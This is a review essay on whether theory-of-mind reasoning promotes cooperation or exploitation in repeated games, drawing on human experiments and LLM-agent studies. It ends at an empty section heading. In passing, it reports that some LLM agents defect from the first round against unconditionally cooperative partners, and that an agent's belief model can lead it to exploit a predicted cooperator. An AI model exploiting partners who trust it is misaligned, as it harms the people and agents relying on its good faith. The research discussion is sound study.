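# Does mentalizing help or hurt cooperation? Evidence from people in repeated games and from teams of LLM agents

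## Repeated social dilemmas and beliefs about beliefs

Mentalizing, which psychologists also call theory of mind, means working out what another agent believes, wants or intends, and using that to predict its actions. In *The role of social cognition in decision making*, Frith and Singer (2008) say that it involves assuming other people have minds like our own. Economists and psychologists use simple games to study how it affects cooperation. In these games, players can work together for a joint gain or take advantage of one another. Developers now run large language models (LLMs) as agents, often several at once, and some instruct an agent to write down what its partner believes before acting. It is an open question whether this makes the agents better partners, and whether mentalizing helps people cooperate.

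*Theory-of-mind Ability and Cooperation* (Ridinger and McBride, 2017) describes three ways mentalizing could affect cooperation. Players who read others accurately can find cooperators and avoid cheats. Understanding others may also raise cooperation by fostering empathy, or lower it by making manipulation easier. In the paper's one-shot games, where two players meet once, players who were better at reading others cooperated more when one player moved first and the other could respond. *Theory of Mind predicts cooperative behavior* (DeAngelo and McCannon, 2017) used the same test of mentalizing but found that high scorers cooperated less and earned more. Its abstract does not specify whether play was one-shot or repeated. This matters because colleagues and trading partners usually meet again, which changes how useful it is to predict what the other will do.

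### The games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players, Ann and Ben, each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below come from Ridinger and McBride, who paid them in dollars. The first number in each cell is Ann's payoff and the second is Ben's.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **Ann defects** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

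Ann earns 2 more by defecting, whatever Ben does. She gets 8 instead of 6 if he cooperates, and 3 instead of 1 if he defects. The same is true for Ben. But if both defect, each gets 3, when each could have had 6 if both had cooperated. A game like this, in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate, is a social dilemma. Exploitation means defecting on a partner whom one expects to cooperate, here to get 8 instead of 6.

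If Ann plays once and cares only about her own money, predicting Ben's choice doesn't help her, because defecting pays 2 more whatever she believes he will do. Her beliefs can affect her choice in a one-shot game only if she cares about something besides money. In Ridinger and McBride's model, she also cares about a norm of cooperation. Breaking the norm lowers her utility by kβ, where k is her sensitivity to the norm and β is the share of other people she believes will follow it. Cooperating is then worth 1 + 5β to her and defecting is worth 3 + 5β − kβ, so she cooperates when kβ is at least 2. If k = 4, she cooperates only if she expects at least half of the others to cooperate.

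Three other games recur in this literature. In a public goods game, several players decide how much money to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally, so each player does best by keeping their own money while the others contribute. In a trust game, one player sends money to a second, the experimenter multiplies it (typically by three), and the second decides how much to send back. The stag hunt resembles the prisoner's dilemma, except that nobody gains by betraying a cooperator. If the lone defector's payoff in the table were 5 instead of 8, Ann would do best to cooperate if Ben cooperates and to defect if he defects. A player who doubts that their partner will cooperate therefore still has reason to play safe by defecting.

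### What a future is worth

A finitely repeated game lasts a known number of rounds. The last round is a one-shot game, so players who care only about money defect in it. They also defect in the round before, because cooperating there can't change what happens in the last round, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An indefinitely repeated game continues after each round with a fixed probability, δ. Players can't reason backward in the same way because no round is certain to be the last.

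Grim trigger is the simplest strategy that uses this future. A player following it cooperates until the partner defects, then defects in every round that remains. Suppose Ben follows it. If Ann always cooperates, she earns 6 in every round, and her expected total is 6/(1 − δ). If she defects now, she earns 8 once and 3 in every later round, for a total of 8 + 3δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

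δ ≥ (8 − 6)/(8 − 3) = 0.4.

The numerator is the immediate gain from cheating, and the denominator is the later drop in payoff from 8 to 3. At exactly 0.4, Ann can expect two-thirds of a further round. She loses 3 per round, so her expected loss is 2, the same as her gain from cheating.

This calculation depends on whether the partner is ready to punish defection. Conditional cooperators, who cooperate if their partner does, use strategies such as grim trigger and tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move). An unconditional cooperator cooperates whatever happens. Against such a partner, Ann earns 8 a round by defecting and 6 by cooperating, so she gains more from defecting the longer the game lasts. Correctly identifying her partner's type can therefore give Ann a reason to cooperate or a reason to defect.

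Above 0.4, two players who both follow grim trigger have no reason to depart from it, and neither do two players who both always defect. Repetition makes cooperation possible but not the only sensible outcome, so what each player expects of the other decides whether they cooperate.

### First-order beliefs

A first-order belief is a belief about what the other player will do. To see how much confidence cooperation requires, suppose Ann thinks that Ben follows either grim trigger or always-defect, and that she chooses between the same two plans. Her expected totals are these:

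| Ann's plan | δ = 0.5, Ben on grim trigger | δ = 0.5, Ben always defects | δ = 0.75, Ben on grim trigger | δ = 0.75, Ben always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 12 | 4 | 24 | 10 |
| Always defect | 11 | 6 | 17 | 12 |

At a continuation probability of 0.5, Ann gains 1 by cooperating if Ben plays grim trigger and loses 2 if he always defects. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile only if she thinks the probability that he plays grim trigger is at least 2/3. At a continuation probability of 0.75, the gain grows to 7 while the loss stays at 2, so the threshold drops to 2/9. For these payoffs, the threshold is 2(1 − δ)/(3δ), where δ is the continuation probability. It equals 1 at δ = 0.4, where Ann would need to be certain that Ben plays grim trigger, and 1/2 at δ = 4/7.

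Real players have more than two plans available, but two plans describe most of what they do. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) estimated that always-defect and tit-for-tat together account for 80 percent of the behaviour of experienced players, and tit-for-tat produces the same totals as grim trigger in the table above. Their experiment also comes close to testing the two thresholds. They had 266 New York University students play between 23 and 77 indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemmas each, with a new random partner for every game. One set of payoffs (40 for joint cooperation, 25 for joint defection, and 50 for a lone defector whose partner gets 12) gives the same minimum continuation probability of 0.4. With these payoffs, the belief needed for cooperation was 0.72 at δ = 0.5, and players cooperated in the first round 18.7 percent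 of the time over all games. At δ = 0.75, the belief needed was 0.27, and they cooperated in the first round 61.1 percent of the time.

The players had to learn this. In their first game the order was reversed, with 54 percent cooperating at δ = 0.5 and 37 percent at δ = 0.75. Much of the learning seems to have come from experience with partners. At δ = 0.75, a player whose previous partner had cooperated in the first round was about 34 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the first round with the next partner, compared with about 8 points at δ = 0.5. This is consistent with players revising their first-order beliefs about the people in the room, although Dal Bó and Fréchette allow that it could have other psychological causes.

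Other evidence is consistent with this, though results vary considerably. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled data from 15 papers on 2,415 participants in one-shot and indefinitely repeated games. By the seventh game, first-round cooperation was 14 percent where rational players could not sustain it and 49 percent where they could. Even when the payoffs and likely length of the game meant that an even chance of a cooperative partner was enough to make cooperating worthwhile, the rate reached only 56 percent.

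### Second-order beliefs

We have not yet explained how Ann forms her estimate of Ben. If Ben reasons as she does, his plan depends on what he expects her to do. To predict him, she needs a second-order belief, which is a belief about what the other player believes, usually about what she will do.

Suppose Ann would cooperate with a willing partner, but thinks Ben sees only a 50% chance that she will cooperate. At δ = 0.5, that is below his threshold of 2/3. Grim trigger would earn him 8 on average and always-defect 8.5, so she expects him to defect, and she defects too. Neither of them needs to be greedy for this to happen. At δ = 0.75, where the game is expected to last longer, the same 50% chance is far above his threshold of 2/9. Grim trigger would now earn Ben 17 on average and always-defect 14.5, so Ann can expect him to cooperate, and she can cooperate too.

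Ann will rarely be sure what Ben thinks. If Ben picks the better plan given his beliefs, he will cooperate when he is confident enough that she will, so Ann has to estimate how likely he is to be that confident. At δ = 0.5, cooperating is her better plan only if she is at least two-thirds sure that he is at least two-thirds sure she will cooperate, which is hard for strangers.

Ann can also misjudge Ben. Suppose he thinks there is a 90 percent chance that she will cooperate, and he follows grim trigger. Ann underestimates his confidence and defects from the start, so she earns 11 and he earns 4, when each could have earned 12. Both would have done better if Ann had been less reflective and just assumed goodwill. She loses only 1 from the error while Ben loses 8, so her own earnings give her only a weak signal that she misjudged him.

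### Reasoning depth

Reasoning depth is the number of layers of "I think that you think" that an agent uses. In the standard version, the level-k model, a level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player makes the best reply to a level-0 partner, and a level-2 player makes the best reply to a level-1 partner. In general, an agent of depth k assumes its partner has depth k − 1. Work on theory of mind often writes ToM-k for the same idea. *Identifying Level-k Reasoning in Repeated Games* (Gill and Rosokha, 2026) builds on 1995 work by the economist Rosemarie Nagel, who tied the levels to orders of belief. In her account, a level-1 player forms beliefs about others' behaviour, and a level-2 player "forms second-order beliefs on the first-order beliefs of the others".

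With the two plans above, a level-1 Ann thinks Ben is equally likely to pick either. At δ = 0.5, an even chance that Ben follows grim trigger is too low to make cooperating worthwhile, so she always defects. A level-2 player expects this and also defects, as do players at every higher level. At δ = 0.75, an even chance is more than enough, and players at every level from 1 upwards follow grim trigger. Deeper reasoning here reinforces the level-1 player's choice, whether that is to cooperate or to defect.

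When players know which round is last, however, deeper reasoning can reduce cooperation. If the reasoning starts from a partner who follows grim trigger throughout, the best reply is to cooperate until the final round and defect there, which earns 8 instead of 6. The best reply to that player is to defect one round sooner, and each further layer of reasoning removes another round of cooperation. Whether deeper reasoning helps or hurts therefore depends on the horizon and on what a player assumes about the simplest kind of partner. It also depends on how many layers the partner actually uses, since an agent that models its partner recursively can easily overestimate or underestimate that number.

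### How researchers measure mentalizing

The most common instrument is the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test. Participants look at 36 photographs cropped to show only a pair of eyes and, for each one, choose which of four words describes what the person is thinking or feeling. The score is the number of correct answers. The test is quick and distinguishes among healthy adults, which tests designed for children generally fail to do. However, according to research reviewed in *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game*, scores correlate strongly with vocabulary and may reflect the recognition of emotions more than inference about beliefs. Their correlation with a test based on understanding a short story is 0.49, so the two tests overlap only in part. In *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties*, Higgins, Savalei and colleagues (2025)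 tested two theoretical accounts of how the answers should group together in nine samples of 558 to 9,267 people. Neither account fitted any of the samples, so the score may not measure a single ability.

False-belief tasks come closer to the definition of mentalizing. The participant learns something that a character in a story does not know, and must say what the character believes. Chang, Armaos and colleagues (2023), in *Mentalizing in an economic games context is associated with enhanced activation*, wrote a version in which the characters play a trust game or bargain over a sum of money. Participants only read about the games and answered questions. This was meant to isolate mentalizing, because a person playing a game also thinks about strategy, fairness and their own earnings, all of which can affect whether they cooperate. The drawback is that an onlooker has nothing at stake. Frith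 and Singer call such tasks "off-line" and contrast them with games, where the participant is one of the players.

A more direct method is to elicit beliefs by asking players what they expect, usually with a bonus for accuracy. Ridinger and McBride asked for first- and second-order beliefs alongside the eyes test. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2024), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, collected only first-order beliefs, in finitely and indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Elicited beliefs show what a player expects in this game from this partner, but not how the player formed that expectation. A player can forecast accurately by counting past moves, without thinking about the partner's mind.

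Finally, a researcher can fit a reasoning depth to a player's choices. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, every player of level 1 or higher defects, so choices alone can't distinguish these levels. Gill and Rosokha point out that the same problem arises when players choose strategies for a repeated game. A player with level-1 beliefs may always defect because she thinks others choose at random, while a player with level-2 beliefs may do so because she expects others to defect. They therefore used both the strategies and the elicited beliefs of 394 students, who each played 25 indefinitely repeated games. In the first game, 15 percent of the students fitted only level 1 and 20 percent fitted only level 2. By the last game, the figures were 8 and 33 percent. Even with both kinds of data, a quarter of the players in the last game fitted both levels equally well, and about a third fitted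 neither.

These measures can give very different results for the same person. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the persistence of strategic sophistication*, gave 116 students an earlier version of the eyes test and then two families of one-shot games. In the first family, where the aim is to choose a number just below the opponent's, eyes-test scores differed between players of different fitted levels (p = 0.015). In the second, where the aim is to guess a multiple of the opponent's guess, they did not (p = 0.934). The first result is weak evidence because it is one of ten such comparisons across five quizzes. A player's fitted level matched across the two families only 27 percent of the time, slightly less than chance would give, so it is hard to treat depth of reasoning as a fixed trait. A study that links "theory of mind" to cooperation has tested only one of these measures,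 and its result may not hold for the others.

### Explicit belief models in LLM agents

Researchers can switch part of the mentalizing process on and off in an LLM agent by adding or removing an explicit belief model. This is a prompt, memory field or module that makes the agent write down what its partner believes or will do before it acts. It may stop at a first-order belief ("the partner will probably cooperate") or include a second-order one ("the partner expects me to defect"). The baseline is the same agent without the belief model. For example, in *Theory of Mind in Prisoner's Dilemma with Small LLMs*, Gunal, Lin and Bouneffouf entered small language models in a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas against classic strategies and added prompts that called for theory of mind.

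A baseline agent may still mentalize, because a language model can anticipate its partner in its ordinary reasoning. Comparing the two agents therefore measures the effect of writing the belief down and acting with it in view. Experiments with people face a similar problem because asking for beliefs may alter play, so Aoyagi and colleagues chose carefully when to introduce their questions.

Many tests of LLM teams use common-interest tasks, in which all players receive the same reward and the only difficulty is coordination. For example, two agents who share one score for carrying boxes through a narrow corridor have no reason to exploit each other. If a belief model lowers their score, the likely causes are a wrong prediction, wasted time, or two agents each adjusting to a move that the other has just abandoned. In a social dilemma, cooperation can also fall because an agent correctly predicts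 that its partner will cooperate, then defects to earn the payoff of 8.

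## The case that mentalizing supports cooperation

Researchers who think mentalizing supports cooperation point out that, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperating benefits a player only with some partners, so people need to tell who will cooperate in return. A partner's moves alone are a poor guide, because a partner who has just defected may be selfish, may have made a mistake, or may be responding to an earlier defection. Someone who considers what the partner was thinking can tell these apart. Other researchers add that beliefs about what a partner expects can themselves motivate cooperation, because people dislike letting down someone who is counting on them.

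### An agent that looks for partners like itself

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, turned the first argument into a computer model. They point out that tit-for-tat only works in a game with two moves, one labelled "cooperate" and the other "defect". In real life the options, the payoffs and the number of people involved change from one occasion to the next. They therefore gave their agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, a set of preferences instead of a fixed rule. With one partner, it chooses the action that maximises

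own payoff + b × partner's payoff,

where b is the probability, in the agent's estimate, that the partner is also a Reciprocator. When b is close to 1, the agent cares about the partner's payoff as much as its own. When b is close to 0, it is selfish.

Suppose Ann and Ben take turns, and on each turn one of them can pay 1 to give the other 3. If Ben is a Reciprocator, giving changes his utility by 3b − 1, so he gives when b is above one-third. He starts with b at one-half and divides the remaining probability equally among the other types in the population. In the main simulations, the other types are Selfish players, who care only about their own payoff, and Altruistic players, who always value everyone's payoff as much as their own and so cooperate unconditionally.

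After each of Ann's moves, Ben applies Bayes' rule. He multiplies the probability of each type by the chance that a player of that type would have made the move, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Players sometimes choose the wrong action by accident, so no single move settles the matter. With the 2.5 percent error rate from the main simulations, Ben's beliefs about Ann work out as follows:

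| What has happened | Reciprocator | Selfish | Altruistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Ann gives on the first turn | 66% | 0.4% | 33% |
| Ann refuses on the first turn | 2% | 96% | 1% |
| Ben refuses, then Ann refuses | 66% | 33% | 0.4% |
| Ben refuses, then Ann gives | 2% | 1% | 96% |

Ann refuses in both the third and fourth rows, but Ben draws opposite conclusions because of his second-order belief, which is his belief about what Ann thinks of him. If Ben has just refused, a Reciprocator in Ann's place would think he was probably selfish and would refuse too, so her refusal is no sign that she is selfish.

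This lets cooperation recover from accidents. Suppose both players are Reciprocators and Ben's refusal was a mistake. After Ann refuses in turn, Ben still thinks there is a 66 percent chance that she is a Reciprocator, so he gives. That brings her estimate of the chance that he is a Reciprocator back to 50 percent, and she gives too. Two tit-for-tat players in the same position would keep refusing until one of them made another mistake.

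In the last row, Ann has given to someone who just refused her, so Ben concludes that she is Altruistic. His b drops to 2 percent and he stops giving, although he expects her to continue. He exploits her because the agent values only the welfare of its own type, which is why Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call it a "parochial cooperator".

To interpret Ann's move, Ben has to know what she believes about him, which depends on what she thinks he believes about her, and so on without end. The usual solution is to stop at a fixed depth of reasoning. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues object that this makes beliefs unstable and that the number of nested models grows exponentially. Their agent instead keeps one set of beliefs for each group of players who have seen the same events, which are the beliefs an outsider would form after watching only those events. Ben assumes that Ann sees him as this outsider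 would, and she assumes the same about how he sees her, so neither has to model the other's beliefs any further. This method depends on both players having seen the same events.

### What the simulations show

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the agent by simulating evolution. In each generation, one player copied the type of another, usually a high earner, and occasionally a player switched to a random type. The first population had ten players, and no two games were alike. Selfish players took over when each pair met fewer than three times, but Reciprocators became the most common type with three or more meetings. With nine meetings, Reciprocators outcompeted Selfish players as long as fewer than 30 percent of moves were mistakes.

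Reciprocators also did well when no two players met more than once, provided that enough of the others could watch. Cooperation under these conditions survived when more than 20 percent of moves were mistakes, but Selfish players took over once players misperceived 7.5 percent of the moves they watched. Misperception does more damage because players form different beliefs while each assumes that everyone saw the same events, so they are wrong about what the others know.

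A second set of simulations used the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, so that the Reciprocator could compete with well-known strategies. These included always-defect, always-cooperate, tit-for-tat, a more forgiving version of it, and an extortion strategy designed to earn more than its partner. They also included the two strategies that had done best in earlier work, win-stay-lose-shift and Forgiver. Win-stay-lose-shift repeats a move that earned a good payoff and otherwise switches, while Forgiver retaliates once and then returns to cooperation. Without the Reciprocator, always-defect was the most common strategy in most conditions. When Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues added the Reciprocator, it became the most common in nearly all the conditions they tried, and average payoffs rose. The older cooperative strategies stopped working once more than 10 percent of moves were mistakes, while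 the Reciprocator kept working at two to three times that rate. Always-defect still won when games were very short or mistakes were very frequent.

In a simulation, researchers can add an agent and keep everything else the same, so the Reciprocator clearly caused the increase in cooperation. It is less clear that its mentalizing did, because the Reciprocator also cares about partners like itself and starts out fairly trusting. Qi and Vul (2020), in *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind*, separated inferring a partner's motives from caring about its payoff. Each of their agents gives its partner's payoff a fixed weight, which is zero for a selfish agent, and only some agents infer their partner's weight from its moves. When every game was a prisoner's dilemma with varying payoffs, tit-for-tat took over. Selfish agents that mentalized did about as well as selfish agents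 that didn't, and generous agents of both kinds soon died out. Selfish mentalizers came to dominate only when the games could have any payoffs. Mentalizing helped them earn more in unfamiliar games but didn't make them cooperative.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compare their agent with other programs, not with human players. They do point out similarities to people, though. For example, the agent forgives a mistake by an established partner more readily than the same mistake early on, much as people give weight to first impressions. They also cite earlier work in which similar Bayesian models matched people's judgements about what others want and believe. This evidence makes the agent a plausible account of human cooperation, but it doesn't show that people cooperate for the same reasons.

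One recent experiment with people does look separately at what players expect and what they value. In Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), *The self-interest of adolescents overrules cooperation in social dilemmas*, 127 adolescents and 134 adults played 120 rounds of a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a program they thought was human. The model that best fitted their choices multiplies the expected chance that the partner will cooperate by the value the player places on mutual cooperation, much as the Reciprocator multiplies b by its partner's payoff.

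Adolescents cooperated less than adults after the partner had cooperated, while the gap after a defection was not statistically significant. Yet the two groups rated the partner as equally cooperative, and the expectations estimated from their choices did not differ significantly. They differed in how much they valued cooperating in return. Adolescents seem to have known that their partner was likely to cooperate and to have defected anyway. Age cannot be randomly assigned, so other differences between the groups could also be responsible. The model used to estimate expectations also updates them from the partner's past moves alone, which need not involve mentalizing. Even so, the result suggests that recognising a cooperative partner is not enough to make someone cooperate.

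### Guilt as a reason to cooperate

Recognising a cooperator doesn't help a selfish player in a one-shot game. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, propose another way for mentalizing to help. People may feel guilty when they give someone less than they think that person expected. For a player who is averse to guilt,

utility = own payoff − γ × (what I think you expected − what you get),

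where γ measures sensitivity to guilt and the second term applies only when there is a shortfall. The second-order belief is now part of what the player wants, and not only a means of predicting the partner.

They tested this with a one-shot trust game. Ann can stay out or trust Ben. If she stays out, they get $5 each. If she trusts him, he can keep $14 and leave her with nothing, or he can take $10 and roll a die for her. She then gets $12 unless the die shows a one, so she gets $10 on average when he rolls. If she gets nothing, she can't tell whether Ben kept the $14 or rolled a one.

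Suppose Ben thinks that Ann put the probability of his rolling at τ, so he believes she expected 10τ dollars. Rolling is worth 10 to him and not rolling is worth 14 − 10γτ, so he rolls if γτ is greater than 0.4. If γ is 0.8, he rolls when he thinks she put the probability above 50 percent. If γ is below 0.4, he never rolls. Mentalizing can also reduce cooperation, because if Ben correctly sees that Ann expects little from him, he has less guilt to avoid.

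Charness and Dufwenberg ran the game with students in California. After everyone had chosen, the students in Ben's role guessed what chance the students in Ann's role had given them of rolling. Without any communication, 44 percent of the students in Ben's role rolled. Those who rolled guessed 54 percent on average, compared with 40 percent for those who didn't. When students in Ben's role could first send a written message, 67 percent rolled, and the gap between the average guesses widened to 73 against 45 percent. In all five versions of the experiment, students who rolled made higher guesses on average than those who didn't, as guilt aversion predicts.

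Many of the messages contained promises. Across the two versions in which players in Ben's role could write, 79 percent of those who promised to roll did so, compared with 33 percent of the rest. Messages from players in Ann's role to players in Ben's did not increase rolling.

The experiment gives good evidence that letting the second player send a message first raises cooperation, because the researchers decided which sessions allowed messages. The evidence on promises is weaker, since people who already meant to roll may have been more likely to promise to. Concern for reputation does not seem to explain the results. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a repeat of the experiment with stricter anonymity, and the data were statistically indistinguishable from the original. A simple dislike of lying can't be the whole explanation either, because beliefs and choices were also linked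 when nobody could send a message. This link is the main evidence for guilt aversion, but it is only a correlation.

### The false-consensus objection

The false consensus effect, people's tendency to assume that others think and act as they do, could produce the same correlation without any guilt. Suppose some players roll because they like being generous, and others never roll. The generous players assume that most people are generous, so they think their partners expect generosity. The others assume that most people keep the money, so they think their partners expect that. If the researcher then asks players what their partners expected, the generous players will give higher numbers, even though these guesses didn't influence their choices. Charness and Dufwenberg acknowledge that their design can't rule this out.

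Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2010), in *Testing guilt aversion*, removed the problem by telling players what their partners actually expected. The partners first guessed how others would behave, with a reward for accuracy, and did not know that anyone would pass on their guesses. The second players saw the guess before choosing, and knew that the partner had made it without expecting them to see it. Since chance decided who saw which guess, a player's own generosity could not have shaped it. If guilt aversion is strong, players who see higher guesses should give more. The 2007 working-paper version reports three one-shot experiments with students in Sweden and Norway:

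| Game | Pairs analysed | Correlation between the partner's guess and generosity |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game (one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say) | 84 | −0.075 |
| Trust game | 88 | 0.085 |
| The die-rolling game of Charness and Dufwenberg, without messages | 44 | −0.071 |

None of the correlations differs significantly from zero. In the die-rolling game, players who rolled had seen an average guess of 42 percent, compared with 46 percent for players who did not roll. The gap that Charness and Dufwenberg found did not appear, although 61 percent of the players still rolled.

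This is stronger evidence about cause than the original correlation, and it suggests that false consensus produced much of that correlation. Guilt could still have a modest effect that the samples were too small to detect. In the trust game, for instance, a 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.13 to 0.29. Seeing a high guess may also have made some players think their partner was greedy, which would work against guilt. The players also couldn't make promises, and people may feel more obliged to meet an expectation they created themselves than a stranger's private guess.

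### Children and autistic players

If cooperation depends on mentalizing, cooperation should increase as children learn to reason about beliefs, and it should be lower among people who find such reasoning difficult. In *The development of interpersonal strategy*, Sally and Hill (2006) tested both predictions with 51 typically developing children aged 6, 8 or 10 and 18 autistic children and teenagers aged 6 to 15. All of them took false-belief tests. The harder test asked about a second-order belief: what a mother thinks her son knows about his birthday present. Seventy-one percent of the 6-year-olds, all of the 10-year-olds and 56 percent of the autistic group passed it.

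The children then played the prisoner's dilemma against a person and against a computer, and again with instructions that encouraged cooperation, earning points they could exchange for stickers. The game appears to have been repeated, since the results include how children responded to a partner's cooperation or defection. The differences between the groups were smaller than Sally and Hill had expected. Younger children were more cautious about starting to cooperate, and autistic children found it harder to change strategy between versions of the game. Sally and Hill conclude that mentalizing is not always necessary in such games, because players can follow a rule such as tit-for-tat instead.

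Cooperation was more closely related to scores on mentalizing tests than to an autism diagnosis. According to *A review of neuroeconomic gameplay in psychiatric disorders*, several studies found that autistic people played the prisoner's dilemma much as others did. But in two of these studies, participants who failed mentalizing tests cooperated less. In one of the two, by Sally and Hill, they were also less likely to exploit a cooperative partner or to answer defection with defection. This fits the idea that mentalizing helps people adjust to a partner, which sometimes means cooperating more and sometimes less.

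Two other studies also suggest that mentalizing supports cooperation. The review *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which children played with a "nice" or a "naughty" child. Autistic and typically developing children judged their partners' behaviour equally well, but only the typically developing children changed how much they cooperated. It is unclear from the review whether the game was repeated. In *Investigation of autistic traits through strategic decision-making in games with adaptive agents* (Craig, Grossman and Krichmar, 2017), people played a series of games with computer agents. People with more autistic traits cooperated less with agents that simulated aspects of mentalizing, but more with agents that followed a fixed strategy. Difficulty with mentalizing therefore need not reduce cooperation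 overall, and its effect may depend on whether the partner is also adapting.

None of these studies can show that mentalizing causes cooperation, because researchers can't assign children an age, a diagnosis or a test score. Children who do well on false-belief tests may differ in other ways that affect how they play. Sally and Hill note that autistic children need better verbal skills than other children to pass even simple false-belief tests, and some may work out the answer through language. Those skills might also help a child understand the rules of a game.

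Cooperation can also improve mentalizing. In *A Cooperation Advantage for Theory of Mind in Children and Adults*, Tsoi, Hamlin and colleagues (2021) assigned 120 four-year-olds to a cooperative or a competitive version of a hiding game. Each child played four rounds with the same adult, trying to make her look under the wrong cup. When the child succeeded, both won a sticker in the cooperative version, but only the child won one in the competitive version. Younger four-year-olds were better at misleading the adult when both would benefit. Tests of memory and self-control showed no such difference, and adults showed the same advantage in an online version of the game. So children who cooperate more may do better on mentalizing tasks partly because cooperative settings help them use the skill.

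### Accurate mentalizing and willingness to help

Most of this research compares people who are better at mentalizing with people who are worse at it. Lehmann, Böckler and colleagues (2022), in *Empathy and correct mental state inferences both promote prosociality*, instead tested whether the same person is more willing to help someone they have just understood correctly than someone they have misunderstood. Their 94 adult participants watched 48 short videos of people telling neutral or sad stories about their lives. After each video, participants answered a multiple-choice question about either what the speaker was thinking or the facts of the story. They then rated from 0 to 6 how willing they would be to help the speaker. Participants did not play a one-shot or repeated game, and they did not actually help anyone.

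Willingness to help averaged 3.82 after a correct answer about the speaker's thoughts and 3.38 after a wrong one. For factual questions, the averages were 3.77 and 3.72, so attention alone probably doesn't explain the larger difference. The emotional content of the story had a much larger effect, raising willingness to help by 1.76 points. People who answered more of the mentalizing questions correctly were not significantly more willing to help overall.

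The main comparison is within each person, so stable differences in kindness or intelligence can't explain the result. But Lehmann and colleagues did not control which questions people got right. Some speakers may have been both easier to understand and more likeable. The researchers also suggest that people may read someone like themselves more accurately, and being alike could make them more willing to help. To show that accuracy itself matters, an experiment would have to change how well people understand a speaker while keeping the speaker and the story the same.

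The participants also had nothing to fear from the people in the videos. Lehmann and colleagues caution that the result may not hold in live interaction, where both people reason about each other. Someone who suspects a partner of bad intentions may become defensive instead of helpful.

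## The case that mentalizing serves exploitation

If Ann can tell that Ben trusts her, she knows she can cheat him at least once. Researchers who link mentalizing with exploitation accept that it helps people recognise cooperators, but they argue that this knowledge is just as useful to someone who wants to take advantage of them.

A selfish player hardly needs mentalizing in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where defecting earns 2 more whatever the partner does. In a repeated game, the best way to exploit Ben depends on what he is like. If he cooperates unconditionally, Ann should defect from the first round, as some LLM agents do with such partners. If he retaliates, she should cooperate until he has too few rounds left to punish her. If he is unsure about her, she can try to shape his opinion, which requires a second-order belief about how he sees her.

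### Good mind readers who cooperate less

The most direct support comes from DeAngelo and McCannon. Participants who scored higher on the eyes test cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma and earned more. The abstract doesn't include the size of these effects or the number of participants. The game was probably one-shot, because DeAngelo and McCannon call it a "standard" prisoner's dilemma in the 2015 working-paper version and treat repeated interaction as a separate explanation for cooperation.

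In that case, the higher earnings are weak evidence of exploitation. Anyone who defects in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma earns more than they would have by cooperating with the same partner, even if they misread that partner completely. High scorers could therefore have earned more just because they defected more often. The same result in a repeated game would be stronger evidence, because partners could have retaliated and high scorers would have had to judge when defecting would go unpunished.

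High scorers who defected exploited their partners only if they expected them to cooperate, and the eyes test doesn't measure that expectation. A player who defects because she expects her partner to defect is protecting herself. Ridinger and McBride used the same test and found more cooperation among high scorers when one player moved first, so the link does not always run in the direction this view predicts.

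### Callousness and exploitativeness

Another approach is to test whether people who are inclined to exploit others follow a partner's behaviour unusually well. Allen, Hallquist and Dombrovski (2024), in *Callousness, exploitativeness, and tracking of cooperation incentives in the human default network*, did this with a modified trust game in which participants made a series of decisions with a partner. Participants also had information about the partner's reputation, and a scanner tracked changes in blood flow in their brains as they played.

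Allen and colleagues fitted a reinforcement learning model to the players' choices. In such a model, a player estimates how rewarding cooperation is and revises that estimate after each outcome, making larger revisions when the outcome is more surprising. They looked for these learning signals in the default network, a group of connected brain regions that is often active when people think about themselves or others.

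The signals were stronger in players who adjusted their cooperation more closely to their partner's. They were weaker in callous people than in compassionate ones, but stronger in exploitative people than in honest and humble ones. Callous participants also paid less attention to the partner's reputation, but exploitative participants did not show this reduced attention. In the University of Pittsburgh's *New Research Captures How Learning to Cooperate Relates to “Dark” Personality Traits*, Dombrovski says exploitative people "cooperate with others selectively when it is to their own advantage".

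This fits the idea that the same ability can serve both kind and selfish ends. But conditional cooperators also follow a partner's cooperation closely, and that is different from defecting on someone who trusts you. The learning model uses only past outcomes, so a player's choices could fit it even if the player never thought about the partner's beliefs. Activity in the default network makes mentalizing more plausible, but it is indirect evidence. As with age or diagnosis, other differences between participants may explain the result.

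According to PsyPost's *Subclinical psychopathy is associated with strategic social behavior* (2021), people with clinical primary psychopathy, which involves callousness and manipulation, tend to defect in all situations. There is some evidence that people with milder forms of these traits exploit others more strategically. Unlike always defecting, choosing when to defect may require mentalizing.

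If exploitation depends on mentalizing, people high in Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others for personal gain, should be good at mentalizing. Studies conflict on whether they are. One possible reason is that the trait combines callousness with exploitativeness, which had opposite relationships with the learning signals in the experiment by Allen and colleagues. Scores on a questionnaire that mixes the two could then correlate positively with mentalizing in one sample and negatively in another. People may also manipulate others often without being skilled at it.

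### Passing as a reciprocator

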